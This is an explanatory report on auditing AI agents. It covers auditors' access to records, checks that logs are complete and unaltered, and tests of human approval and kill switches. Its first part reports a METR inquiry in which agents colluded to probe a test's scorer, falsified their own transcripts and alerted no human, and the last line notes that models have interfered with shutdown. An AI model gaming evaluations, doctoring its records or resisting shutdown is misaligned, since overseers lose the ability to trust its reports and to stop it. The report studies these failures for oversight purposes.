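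During the second visit, in early August, they tested how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random, identified 15 that concerned the attack, and searched for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI then ran a larger check, which indicated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI responded by running a simple search for every agent that had used the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their test on the third visit, they traced 99 of 100 messages to agents in the collection. Many transcripts had small gaps, so they estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity.

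The extra records changed the findings. The team learned only on its third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an auditor who accepted OpenAI's first selection might never have discovered. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained such entries, though all those METR found were small experiments.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack, apparently looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

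Several important questions remained open:

- OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work.
- METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- The investigators could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.
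- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each set of data.
- Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

Even this limited inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR took no fee. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text the team's software could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. Without such help, an auditor might receive all the records and still be unable to examine them in time.

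METR has separately called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. It acknowledges that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

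METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. OpenAI was more generous with its records than this complaint suggests, since it invited the team back twice. But the team's access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. With a legal right of access, METR could have demanded all the records on the first day and would have had less reason to worry about being invited back.

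Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for months or years, might also have started faster, because they already know where the records are when something goes wrong. METR's team needed more than two weeks after its first visit began to obtain a nearly complete set of transcripts. Embedded evaluators can also watch managers make decisions, which the third of the four assurance levels described earlier would require.

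Auditors who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions, and they cannot be fully frank if the company can remove them at any time. They would need a fixed term and a right to publish their findings. Embedding auditors this way might be justified for a developer that runs thousands of powerful agents internally, but it would be excessive for the refund firm.

### When the deployer only rents the model

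A payments firm that rents its model from a developer can open its own records to an auditor, but it cannot hand over the model. It may not know when the developer has changed the model. The auditor could obtain evidence about the model under the firm's contract with the developer, from a report on the developer's own audit, or through a legal right to question the developer.

A good contract would require the developer to announce model changes in advance, keep the old version available long enough to compare it with the new one, and supply its test results for the version in use. It would also give the auditor a named contact and a deadline for answers. A large bank may be able to negotiate these terms, but few small deployers could.

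Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. This gives providers more leverage, but the article gives no similar right to a provider's customers or their auditors.

The twelve-person IT contractor downloaded a freely available model, so it has no developer to call. But it holds the weights and could give its auditor white-box access to them. The auditor might still know little about how the developer trained the model.

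For small deployers, the most practical source would be an audit report that the developer commissions and shares with its customers, as payroll processors do. The deployer's auditor would have to check that the report covers the right model version, subjects and dates. An Illinois report would be of limited use to the payments firm because it would cover how the developer manages catastrophic risks, not whether the model obeys instructions hidden in a receipt. Customers would also normally see only the redacted version.

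Different audit dates can leave another gap. If the developer's audit ends in June and the payments firm's audit ends in December, no outsider has checked the model since June. The developer could issue a written statement about changes made since then, but the payments firm's auditor would have to take it on trust or test the current version.

A direct legal right would let the deployer's auditor question the developer regardless of the contract. This would help deployers with little bargaining power, but it could overwhelm developers. If 3,000 high-tier deployments used models from five developers, each developer would face an average of 600 audits a year, with many auditors asking the same questions. Each audit would also create another chance of a leak.

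A direct right of access would therefore work best as a fallback for questions the shared report doesn't answer, such as whether a known fault affected the version the payments firm used in March.

### Protecting secrets

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Thieves or foreign governments might want a model's weights, privacy law restricts some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An auditor who works for several rivals might carry ideas from one to another. Brundage and colleagues accept these concerns but point out that companies already share secrets under controlled conditions, for example when one company considers buying another.

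In a corporate merger, advisers often examine sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital workspace. AI auditors could work in a similar room on the company's premises, or use monitored computers that the company provides. Either arrangement would make it much harder to take files away, but the company may be able to watch what the auditor examines and prepare for the next test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments that also stop the company from observing or influencing the tests.

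Dividing the work among the audit team limits how much any one person learns. One member might examine the security of the refund agents' credentials, while another reads the customer records. But both may miss a danger that arises from the combination, as with the two agents described earlier, which were safe separately but together let a thief collect refunds. The lead auditor should see enough of both parts to notice such a danger.

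Confidentiality terms cost less than either measure and are easy to combine with both. They can make auditors liable for leaks, and a professional body could punish auditors who break the terms. The terms should still let the auditor report the conclusion and any refusal of access, so that a company cannot use them to hide bad results.

Software may eventually reduce how much auditors and companies need to trust each other. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested its PySyft system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. PySyft uses protected areas of a computer chip to let an evaluator test a model while both parties keep their material private. So far, they have tried it only on small systems that were not in production. Auditors also need a promise that the company will not read their private test questions or use them for training. They can add distinctive markers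 to the questions that may later show whether the company broke that promise.

Most of these objections are weaker for the refund agents. The firm's permission lists and change records contain little that a rival AI developer would want, although a fraudster might want them. The logs contain customers' personal data, but the firm could replace names and account numbers with codes, as long as the auditor can still match each refund to the bank's records.

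### How to report a refusal

If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. They cite two accounting standards as precedents. Under one of them, the international standard ISA 705, an accountant who can't obtain enough evidence qualifies the opinion if the missing evidence could matter to part of the accounts, and gives no opinion if it could undermine the whole. This is more cautious than the phrase "adverse inference" suggests, because the accountant does not conclude that the accounts are false. If managers caused the problem and will not back down, the accountant may have to resign.

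The same approach would suit agent audits. Suppose the payments firm refuses a test of the stop button because it might disrupt customers, then also refuses a test at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for such disputes. If that fails, the auditor could write: "We could not determine whether the agents stop within 60 seconds, because the firm did not allow us to test the button, even at night." The auditor's conclusion on the $500 payment limit could still stand. But if the firm had withheld all its logs, the auditor should give no overall opinion.

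If a firm refuses to let the auditor test a criterion, the regulator should treat that criterion as failed, unless the firm can show that it was unable to provide the evidence. Otherwise, a firm that knows its stop button is broken would do better to refuse the test than to allow it.

A deployer that rents its model should not fail the audit merely because it lacks the weights. The audit report should state what the auditor could not examine, who holds it and whether the deployer asked for it. If the developer ignored the request, the report should name the developer.

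Illinois requires the auditor to describe the nature of the information reviewed but does not expressly require a list of what the developer withheld. Auditors should include that list anyway. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, but it would struggle to argue that its refusal to share information falls into either category.

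## Checking that the logs are complete and unaltered

Even with full access to the refund agents' logs, an auditor can't assume the logs are accurate. A log has integrity if nobody has changed or deleted its entries, and it is complete if it recorded every event it should have. These properties need separate tests, because an unaltered log may still omit much of what the agents did.

### What a log entry should contain

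The auditor should be able to reconstruct an action without relying on explanations from the people who run the agent. For agents, this means recording a whole chain of decisions and actions and not merely a model's output, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). At the payments firm, the entry for a $620 refund, which needed a supervisor's approval, might contain the following:

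| Detail | Example | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 10:02:14 UTC | Whether the approval came before the payment |
| Agent and version | Refund agent 17, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Whether a known fault affected this refund |
| Instruction | The customer's message and the task the agent received | Whether somebody tricked the agent |
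| Tool call | Pay $620 for order 48213 to the account ending 0417 | Whether the amount and account were right |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Whether the bank's records agree |
| Credential | Agent 17's own payment key and its limit at the time | Whether the agent had permission |
| Human approval | The supervisor's name, the time, and the order, amount and account approved | Whether a person approved this particular refund |
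| Links | A case number and the number of the preceding event | How the refund began |

The log should also record failed attempts. If an agent tried to pay $900 five times and the bank blocked each payment, the auditor would still want to know.

A log can meet a draft technical standard and still omit useful details. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) proposed ways to identify agents and control their permissions with existing internet standards. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of those standards, adopted the draft. Its successor, AIMS, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these fields include the action requested but omit details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. A refund log could meet this minimum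 without showing whether the agent paid $40 or $4,000.

Approval records can also be weaker than they look. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent emails a document after a user clicks to confirm in the agent's chat window. Company policy requires an approval naming the recipient and the document from a separate authorization server, but that server has none. Because the agent's own software recorded the click, the record shows only that someone using that account confirmed something. For refunds above $500, the approval record should come from a system that the agents cannot write to.

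### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it has no list for a recruitment agent. The biometric logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

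Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that financial institutions instead keep these logs as part of the records that financial law already requires, and that authorities can demand logs from a provider by making a reasoned request. The Act gives private auditors no such power.

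The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the logging rules and the other high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The logging rules would not cover the refund agents.

Six months of logs is not enough for an annual audit. If a deployer deletes each entry after six months and the auditor arrives on 31 December, the entries from before July are gone. A longer period might be "appropriate" under the Act, but the Act does not mention annual audits. An audit law should therefore set its own minimum, perhaps 18 months, so that the auditor has the whole year and a second auditor has time to repeat the tests. The words "under their control" leave another gap, because the agent may use an outside tool whose logs neither the provider nor the deployer controls.

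*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can also satisfy the duty to record events without showing whether anyone could oversee the agent effectively. Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what to record. Public consultation on the draft European standard covering logs ended on 20 August 2026. In late September, Zhao found that the European standard was still awaiting approval and that an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage.

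### How a hash chain reveals an edit

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that match it. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint covers both the new log entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || e(i))

Here e(i) is the entry at position i, h(i) is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and the two vertical bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end.

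Real fingerprints are too long to calculate by hand (the common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters), so the following example uses the remainder after dividing by 97 as its hash function. Each entry holds only a refund amount, and the chain starts at 0.

| Entry | Original refund | Joined number | Fingerprint | Refund after the edit | Joined number | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
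| 1 | $40 | 040 | 40 | $40 | 040 | 40 |
| 2 | $900 | 40900 | 63 | $90 | 4090 | 16 |
| 3 | $25 | 6325 | 20 | $25 | 1625 | 73 |

Suppose an agent paid $900 without approval, and an engineer later changes the amount in entry 2 of the log to $90 to hide it. The auditor recalculates the fingerprint for entry 2 and gets 16, but the log still contains 63. If the engineer replaces 63 with 16, the recalculated fingerprint for entry 3 is 73, but the log contains 20. The engineer must therefore recalculate the fingerprint for entry 2 and every later entry to hide the edit.

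The toy function has only 97 possible fingerprints, so about one random edit in 97 would go undetected. SHA-256 has 2^256, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorization system that also numbers each log entry in sequence. Its checking program reports the first break in the chain and whether it was caused by a missing number, a wrong link to the previous entry or a changed entry.

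### What a hash chain cannot reveal

A valid chain shows only that the entries and fingerprints fit together. At least three kinds of false log would pass this test:

- **An event that the software never recorded.** If the log omitted the $900 refund from the start, the chain would contain $40 and $25, with fingerprints 40 and 48, and would look perfectly normal.
- **A deleted tail.** If somebody removes entry 3, the first two entries still have the correct fingerprints. Sequence numbers don't help, because there is no gap between 1 and 2.
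- **A full rewrite.** Whoever controls the log can change $900 to $90 and replace the old fingerprints with 16 and 73. The calculation takes almost no time, even for a long log.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain against software that writes a false log as it runs. They modified a coding agent's harness, the software that passes the model's instructions to its tools and records what happens. In 14 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness falsified the entries before calculating their fingerprints.

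### Outside timestamps, Merkle trees and separate custody

An auditor can detect that entries were deleted from the end of the log, or that the whole log was rewritten, if someone outside the firm has kept an earlier fingerprint. For instance, the payments firm could send its latest fingerprint every hour to a timestamping service, which would sign it with the date and time. The service would learn nothing about the refunds.

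If the service stamped the fingerprint 20 at noon, a log rewritten that afternoon would end in 73 and would not match. A log without its last entry would not contain 20. But stamping protects only entries made before the latest stamp. The firm issues about 114 refunds an hour, so somebody could still alter or delete roughly that many before the next stamp. The service or the auditor should also keep copies of the stamps, or the firm could delete the end of a log along with the stamps that cover it.

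A dishonest firm could also keep two logs from the start, have both stamped, and later show the auditor the more flattering one. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a list where entries can be added but not changed or removed, and every reader sees the same history. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes registering important agent records in such a list. If the firm had to register every log under its own name, a second one would be visible. The proposal is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted.

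Transparency logs commonly use Merkle trees, which make it much quicker to check a single entry. In a log with four entries, the software calculates a fingerprint for each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. It then joins those two and calculates a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the tree, the firm supplies that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the combined fingerprint of the first two. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with a copy held outside the firm.

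For one million entries, this proof needs only about 20 fingerprints, and the auditor doesn't have to see other customers' records. With an ordinary chain, the auditor would need every entry in between to check a January entry against December's final fingerprint. A similarly short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. This lets the auditor detect entries that were rewritten or deleted from the end of the log, but only if someone outside the firm kept yesterday's root.

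Timestamps and hash trees can show that entries have disappeared but cannot restore them. If someone other than the agents' operator keeps a copy, the missing entries can be recovered from it. The operator could send each entry, as soon as the agent creates it, to an outside company or to storage that blocks changes for a fixed period. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that a log that only allows additions is not enough if the operator still runs it, because outsiders must trust the operator.

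The model's supplier may already hold copies of the agent's calls to the model. Dai and colleagues recorded all 708 calls in one set of tests and later retrieved the supplier's copies, which matched their records exactly. A deployer that rents its model could arrange for its auditor to make the same comparison, if the supplier keeps its copies long enough.

For the refund agents, hourly timestamps and a copy of the logs held by an outside custodian would probably be enough. A Merkle tree would be worth adding if the auditor often needed to check individual entries without seeing the rest.

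### Testing completeness with records the agent cannot write

None of these methods can find a refund that never entered the log. Zhao shows why by imagining two versions of the same month, identical except that in one the agent also took a forbidden action and left it out of its log. Because the log is the same in both versions, the auditor cannot tell them apart from the log alone and needs a record written by someone other than the agent.

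To check refunds, the auditor should compare the log with the bank's ledger, because the agents can cause payments but cannot edit the ledger. The auditor should look for both payments missing from the log and logged refunds missing from the ledger. In the second case, an agent may have told a customer that the money was on its way after the bank had rejected the payment.

The auditor should match each logged refund to a bank payment, and each payment to a logged refund, by bank reference, amount and account. Comparing totals is not enough, because 12 unlogged payments and 12 logged payments that never happened would leave the two totals equal. Some differences will have an innocent explanation, such as a refund logged on 31 December that the bank processes on 2 January. Others need investigation, such as a single log entry that matches two payments because the agent tried again after a time-out.

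Different actions leave different outside records:

| Agent's action | Record for comparison | What might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a refund | Bank ledger | Payments from an account that the auditor doesn't know about |
| Refuses a refund | Customer messages stored by the mail or chat server | Requests made by telephone |
| Sends an email | Mail gateway that all outgoing email must pass through | Messages sent through a web browser |
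| Changes a permission | Records of the system that manages accounts | Changes by an agent that can edit those records |
| Calls a model | The model supplier's copies | Calls to another supplier's model |

The IT contractor has a harder problem, because an agent with administrator rights may be able to edit the servers' own logs. Each server should send a copy of every event, as it happens, somewhere the agent cannot access.

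Work by Dai and colleagues suggests that incomplete logs are a practical problem. They examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. One widely used coding harness, SWE-agent, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection, yet the resulting logs looked orderly.

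Reading logs more carefully would not reliably reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and tested whether three AI models and a panel of people could detect the changes. One model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. The human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies.

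The researchers then installed a separate recorder outside the harness and checked its records and the harness's log against each other. In a test with the matching rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The agents worked on coding tasks for at most seven minutes, so a busy payment system would probably produce more innocent mismatches. But the advantage over reading the log is too large to depend on the type or length of the task.

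The position of the second recorder also matters. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log. A recorder between the harness and the model captured the same false result. A recorder of what the computer had actually done revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change. For a refund, the equivalent record is the bank's ledger, not a copy of the agent's conversation with the model.

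Sometimes the outside record is missing too. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, a company loses an hour of approval records while moving them to new storage. Zhao would report that nobody can tell whether an email sent in that hour was approved, and would report the loss as a failure of record-keeping. The payments firm's auditor could do the same if approvals for several large refunds disappeared. The firm would have failed the records criterion for those refunds, but the auditor could not determine whether it broke the payment limit.

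### How many records to check

An auditor who checks only a sample of refunds must draw it from the bank's records, because a sample drawn from the log cannot include refunds that are missing from the log.

Suppose a share p of all refunds is unlogged. The chance that one randomly chosen refund is in the log is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all are is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the auditor needs a sample large enough to make this chance no more than 5%:

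n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The auditor rounds the result up. For p = 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299 randomly selected refunds with none missing. The earlier sample of 300 payments for testing the agents' decisions is based on the same calculation.

| Largest unlogged share the auditor wants to rule out | Random refunds to check, with none missing | Unlogged refunds this could still allow among one million |
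|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Almost 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | Almost 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | Almost 100 |

The records criterion proposed earlier requires complete entries for 9,999 of every 10,000 refunds, so a sample of 299 is about a hundred times too small to test it.

The formula also offers little protection against deliberate concealment. If an employee used the agents to make 50 unlogged refunds of $500 each, totaling $25,000, a sample of 299 from one million would have about a 1.5% chance of including any of them.

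The auditor should match every record when both sets are electronic and share a reference number, because software can compare a million refunds quickly. The auditor should also do this when one missing event could be disastrous, as with the IT contractor's 3,000 commands a year. Sampling is better for checks that require a person to read something, such as comparing the customer's original message with the instruction in the log.

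### Shared credentials

Finding an unlogged payment does not show who made it. Zhao describes a mail gateway that recorded four emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log contained three. Either the agent or a person using the same account might have sent the fourth. If the 200 refund agents and several employees share one bank login, the payments firm's auditor will face the same uncertainty.

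Each agent should have its own credentials. Kühlewind and Birkholz want these to be short-lived and bound to a secret key that the agent's software creates and keeps, so that another program cannot simply copy them. They also suggest marking an agent's identity to distinguish it from a person's or an ordinary program's. The auditor can test whether agents have their own credentials by comparing the list of active credentials with the list of agents and looking for credentials that more than one agent or person has used.

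### Sub-agents

An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, nobody can tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

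In this design, each handover creates a record of who gave the task to whom, with what permissions and until when. Every participant also records the same case number and the number of the previous event. The refund auditor could start from a payment in the bank's ledger and follow these numbers back to the customer's request. If the trail stops at a sub-agent, the auditor knows which records are missing.

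*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when several agents contribute to a decision, there may be no single log that contains all of it. The auditor may also need records from several companies, so a deployer's contracts should require its suppliers to provide them. Even Kühlewind and Birkholz's design does not help if an outside service refuses to record what happened, or if all the operators work together to deceive the auditor.

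### Clock errors

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an auditor of several agents must combine logs kept by different clocks. In Zhao's example of a properly approved email, the authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. If the authorization server's clock were five seconds slow, the person would have approved the email one second after it was delivered.

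The deployer should synchronise its clocks, record how far they drift and use one time zone. For important actions, the log should also show the order of events directly. If the bank accepts a large refund only with an approval number that the approval system has already issued, the auditor can tell that the approval came first without relying on either clock.

### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

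Refund logs contain names, messages and account details, which the firm may have to delete under privacy law. Removing a whole entry would break the hash chain. The authorization system in *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting sensitive content, storing it separately and calculating the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the fingerprint and the decision, and records the deletion in the chain.

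The fingerprint can reveal personal data if the original was short. For example, someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible telephone number and see which one matches. To prevent this, the firm can add a random secret value to the data before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value along with the data. A case number shared across several companies can also let them follow one customer's activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting such numbers so that only the auditor can read them.

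Once a firm deletes the content of messages from its logs, an auditor can still confirm that a decision took place but cannot check whether the customer's message justified it. The firm should therefore keep the content until the audit is finished, unless the law requires earlier deletion. In that case, the firm should record which entries it deleted, when and on what legal ground.

### Recorded reasoning as evidence

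Some logs also contain the model's written reasoning. Suppose an entry reads, "The customer sent a photograph of the broken lamp, so the refund is justified." The auditor can compare the log with the supplier's copy to check whether the model wrote that sentence, and can check whether the photograph exists. Neither check proves that the photograph was the reason for the refund. An agent may also falsify its own transcript, as the Hugging Face case showed.

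AI systems that read logs can also give such statements too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked three models to explain what had happened in each run and to quote their evidence. The models overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words. When the harness had added a false closing sentence to the log, one model repeated it as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

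An auditor who uses AI to read logs should have ordinary software label each passage by who wrote it. An agent's recorded reasoning is most useful for deciding where to look. If an agent wrote that it could avoid the $500 refund limit by splitting a refund in two, the auditor should search the bank's ledger for split refunds. If the ledger shows split refunds but the agent's reasoning explains them innocently, the auditor should rely on the ledger.

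## Testing human override and shutdown

The auditor must also check whether people at the payments firm can step in while the refund agents are working, because even a complete log may not be read until the money is gone. They can step in in four ways, and a firm may be good at one and bad at another.

| Function | What a person does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows or refuses an action before it happens | A supervisor approves a fraudulent $620 refund without reading the request |
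| Correction | Changes or reverses one action | A supervisor cancels a refund on screen after the bank has already paid it |
| Pause | Stops an agent for a while and leaves its permissions in place | The agent finishes five refunds that it had already started |
| Group halt | Stops all the agents and revokes their credentials | A sub-agent carries on with a credential that nobody revoked |

Override, which includes approval and correction, affects a single action. A kill switch halts an agent or a group of agents and removes their power to act. A pause is enough when a supervisor wants to look into an odd refund. If an attacker has taken control of an agent, the firm also needs to revoke its credentials, because the attacker might restart the agent or use the credentials elsewhere.

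### The human-oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and notice malfunctions, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

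The article expressly requires prior human approval only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work.

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop and no schedule for testing it, and it doesn't mention sub-agents or credentials. It also doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to restart.

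According to Nannini and colleagues, the draft European standard on logging also covers human oversight, so it might supply some of this detail. Until it does, a recruitment agent's provider could argue that a stop button that takes ten minutes to work meets the wording of Article 14. An auditor needs a numerical criterion, such as the 60-second limit proposed earlier for the refund agents, although Article 14 would not cover those agents.

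### How often supervisors miss mistakes

Approval protects customers only if the supervisor notices what is wrong. Three experiments published in 2026 suggest that people often don't.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action together approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they reviewed, or 40%. Thirty of them approved a nearly harmless telephone call to the airport. Excluding that call, they still approved a high share, 32%.

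Another 35 participants wrote rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action, they could allow it, forbid it or require the assistant to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan assigned some of these participants to the group without randomisation, which weakens the comparison. Even so, a deployer can't rely on rules that mostly require the agent to ask.

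What the supervisor sees on the screen also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Some unsafe requests looked innocent in isolation. In one scenario, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but it has filled the report with invoice data that the user told it not to share. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different display:

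| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

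The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, and the researchers did not register their analysis in advance. The improvement from the first display to the third is larger, and suggests that a firm should show its supervisors the customer's request and the agent's earlier steps, even though reading them takes longer. The invoice supervisor described earlier has 18 seconds for each approval, about as long as volunteers took with the worst display. At 33 seconds each, the payments firm's staff could review all 20,000 large refunds in about 184 hours a year, so the firm has little reason to hurry them.

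Supervisors may also misjudge how carefully they have checked an agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people with some programming skill supervise a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the basic checks didn't reveal. Participants failed to find and fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks that had one, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

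A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed openly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these numbers are small. Results also improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out. Practice might explain some of that improvement, but giving feedback takes little enough effort to be worth trying.

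None of these participants supervised agents for a living, and they had little to lose by being wrong. Professionals might do better. But Yan's participants needed only about 11 minutes and Hossain and colleagues' participants needed about 20, which is probably too short for approval fatigue to develop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses this term for what happens when users face so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval.

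Some users let agents act without asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and 80 of them involved a user who had done this. The reports can't show how common this is among all users, but they give an auditor a reason to check whether anyone at a firm has switched the approval step off.

### Testing approval and correction

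To measure how well supervisors work, the auditor could plant ten faulty refund requests a month among their usual ones, adding only 120 a year to the normal 20,000. The firm would block payment of the planted requests at its connection to the bank, so it would lose no money if a supervisor approved one. Some planted requests should arrive at the end of a shift, and some should look harmless until the supervisor reads the earlier steps. The auditor should also count how many valid requests each supervisor refuses, because a supervisor who refused every request would catch every faulty one.

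Each planted request should clearly break a written rule. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 agent actions were risky, so an auditor who planted debatable cases would partly be measuring differences of opinion. The firm should tell supervisors in advance that it plants requests, and afterwards which ones they missed. If many supervisors miss the same kind of request, the cause is probably the screen or the workload. A careless testing programme could turn supervisors into "liability sponges", a term Perez cites for humans who absorb the blame for an automated system without having real control over it.

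Even a careful supervisor also needs software that waits for a decision. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks. In all five that offer approval before an action, a second action could go ahead while the first was awaiting a decision. At the payments firm, an agent might ask for approval of a $620 refund and meanwhile email the customer that the money is on its way. In tests with live AI models, the second action went ahead early in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural tasks, the models usually made one change at a time, so the fault stayed hidden, and a firm could use such software for months without noticing it. The auditor can check for the fault by having an agent request two linked actions together in the test environment, then refusing one and checking what happened to both.

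To check whether mistakes can be corrected, the auditor could try to reverse test refunds perhaps ten seconds, ten minutes and two days after the agent issued them. This would show how long a supervisor has to undo a refund. In the incidents described in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), users often regained control only after the agent had begun or completed the harmful action.

### A procedure for testing the kill switch

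Perez used two AI models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where stopping the system would have been possible in principle, agents mostly lacked a technical means of being stopped, while systems that spread false information mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to intervene. Reported incidents are not a fair sample of all failures, but the finding is a good reason to test both the stop mechanism and the people who would use it.

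In laboratory tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a kill switch must work without the agent's cooperation.

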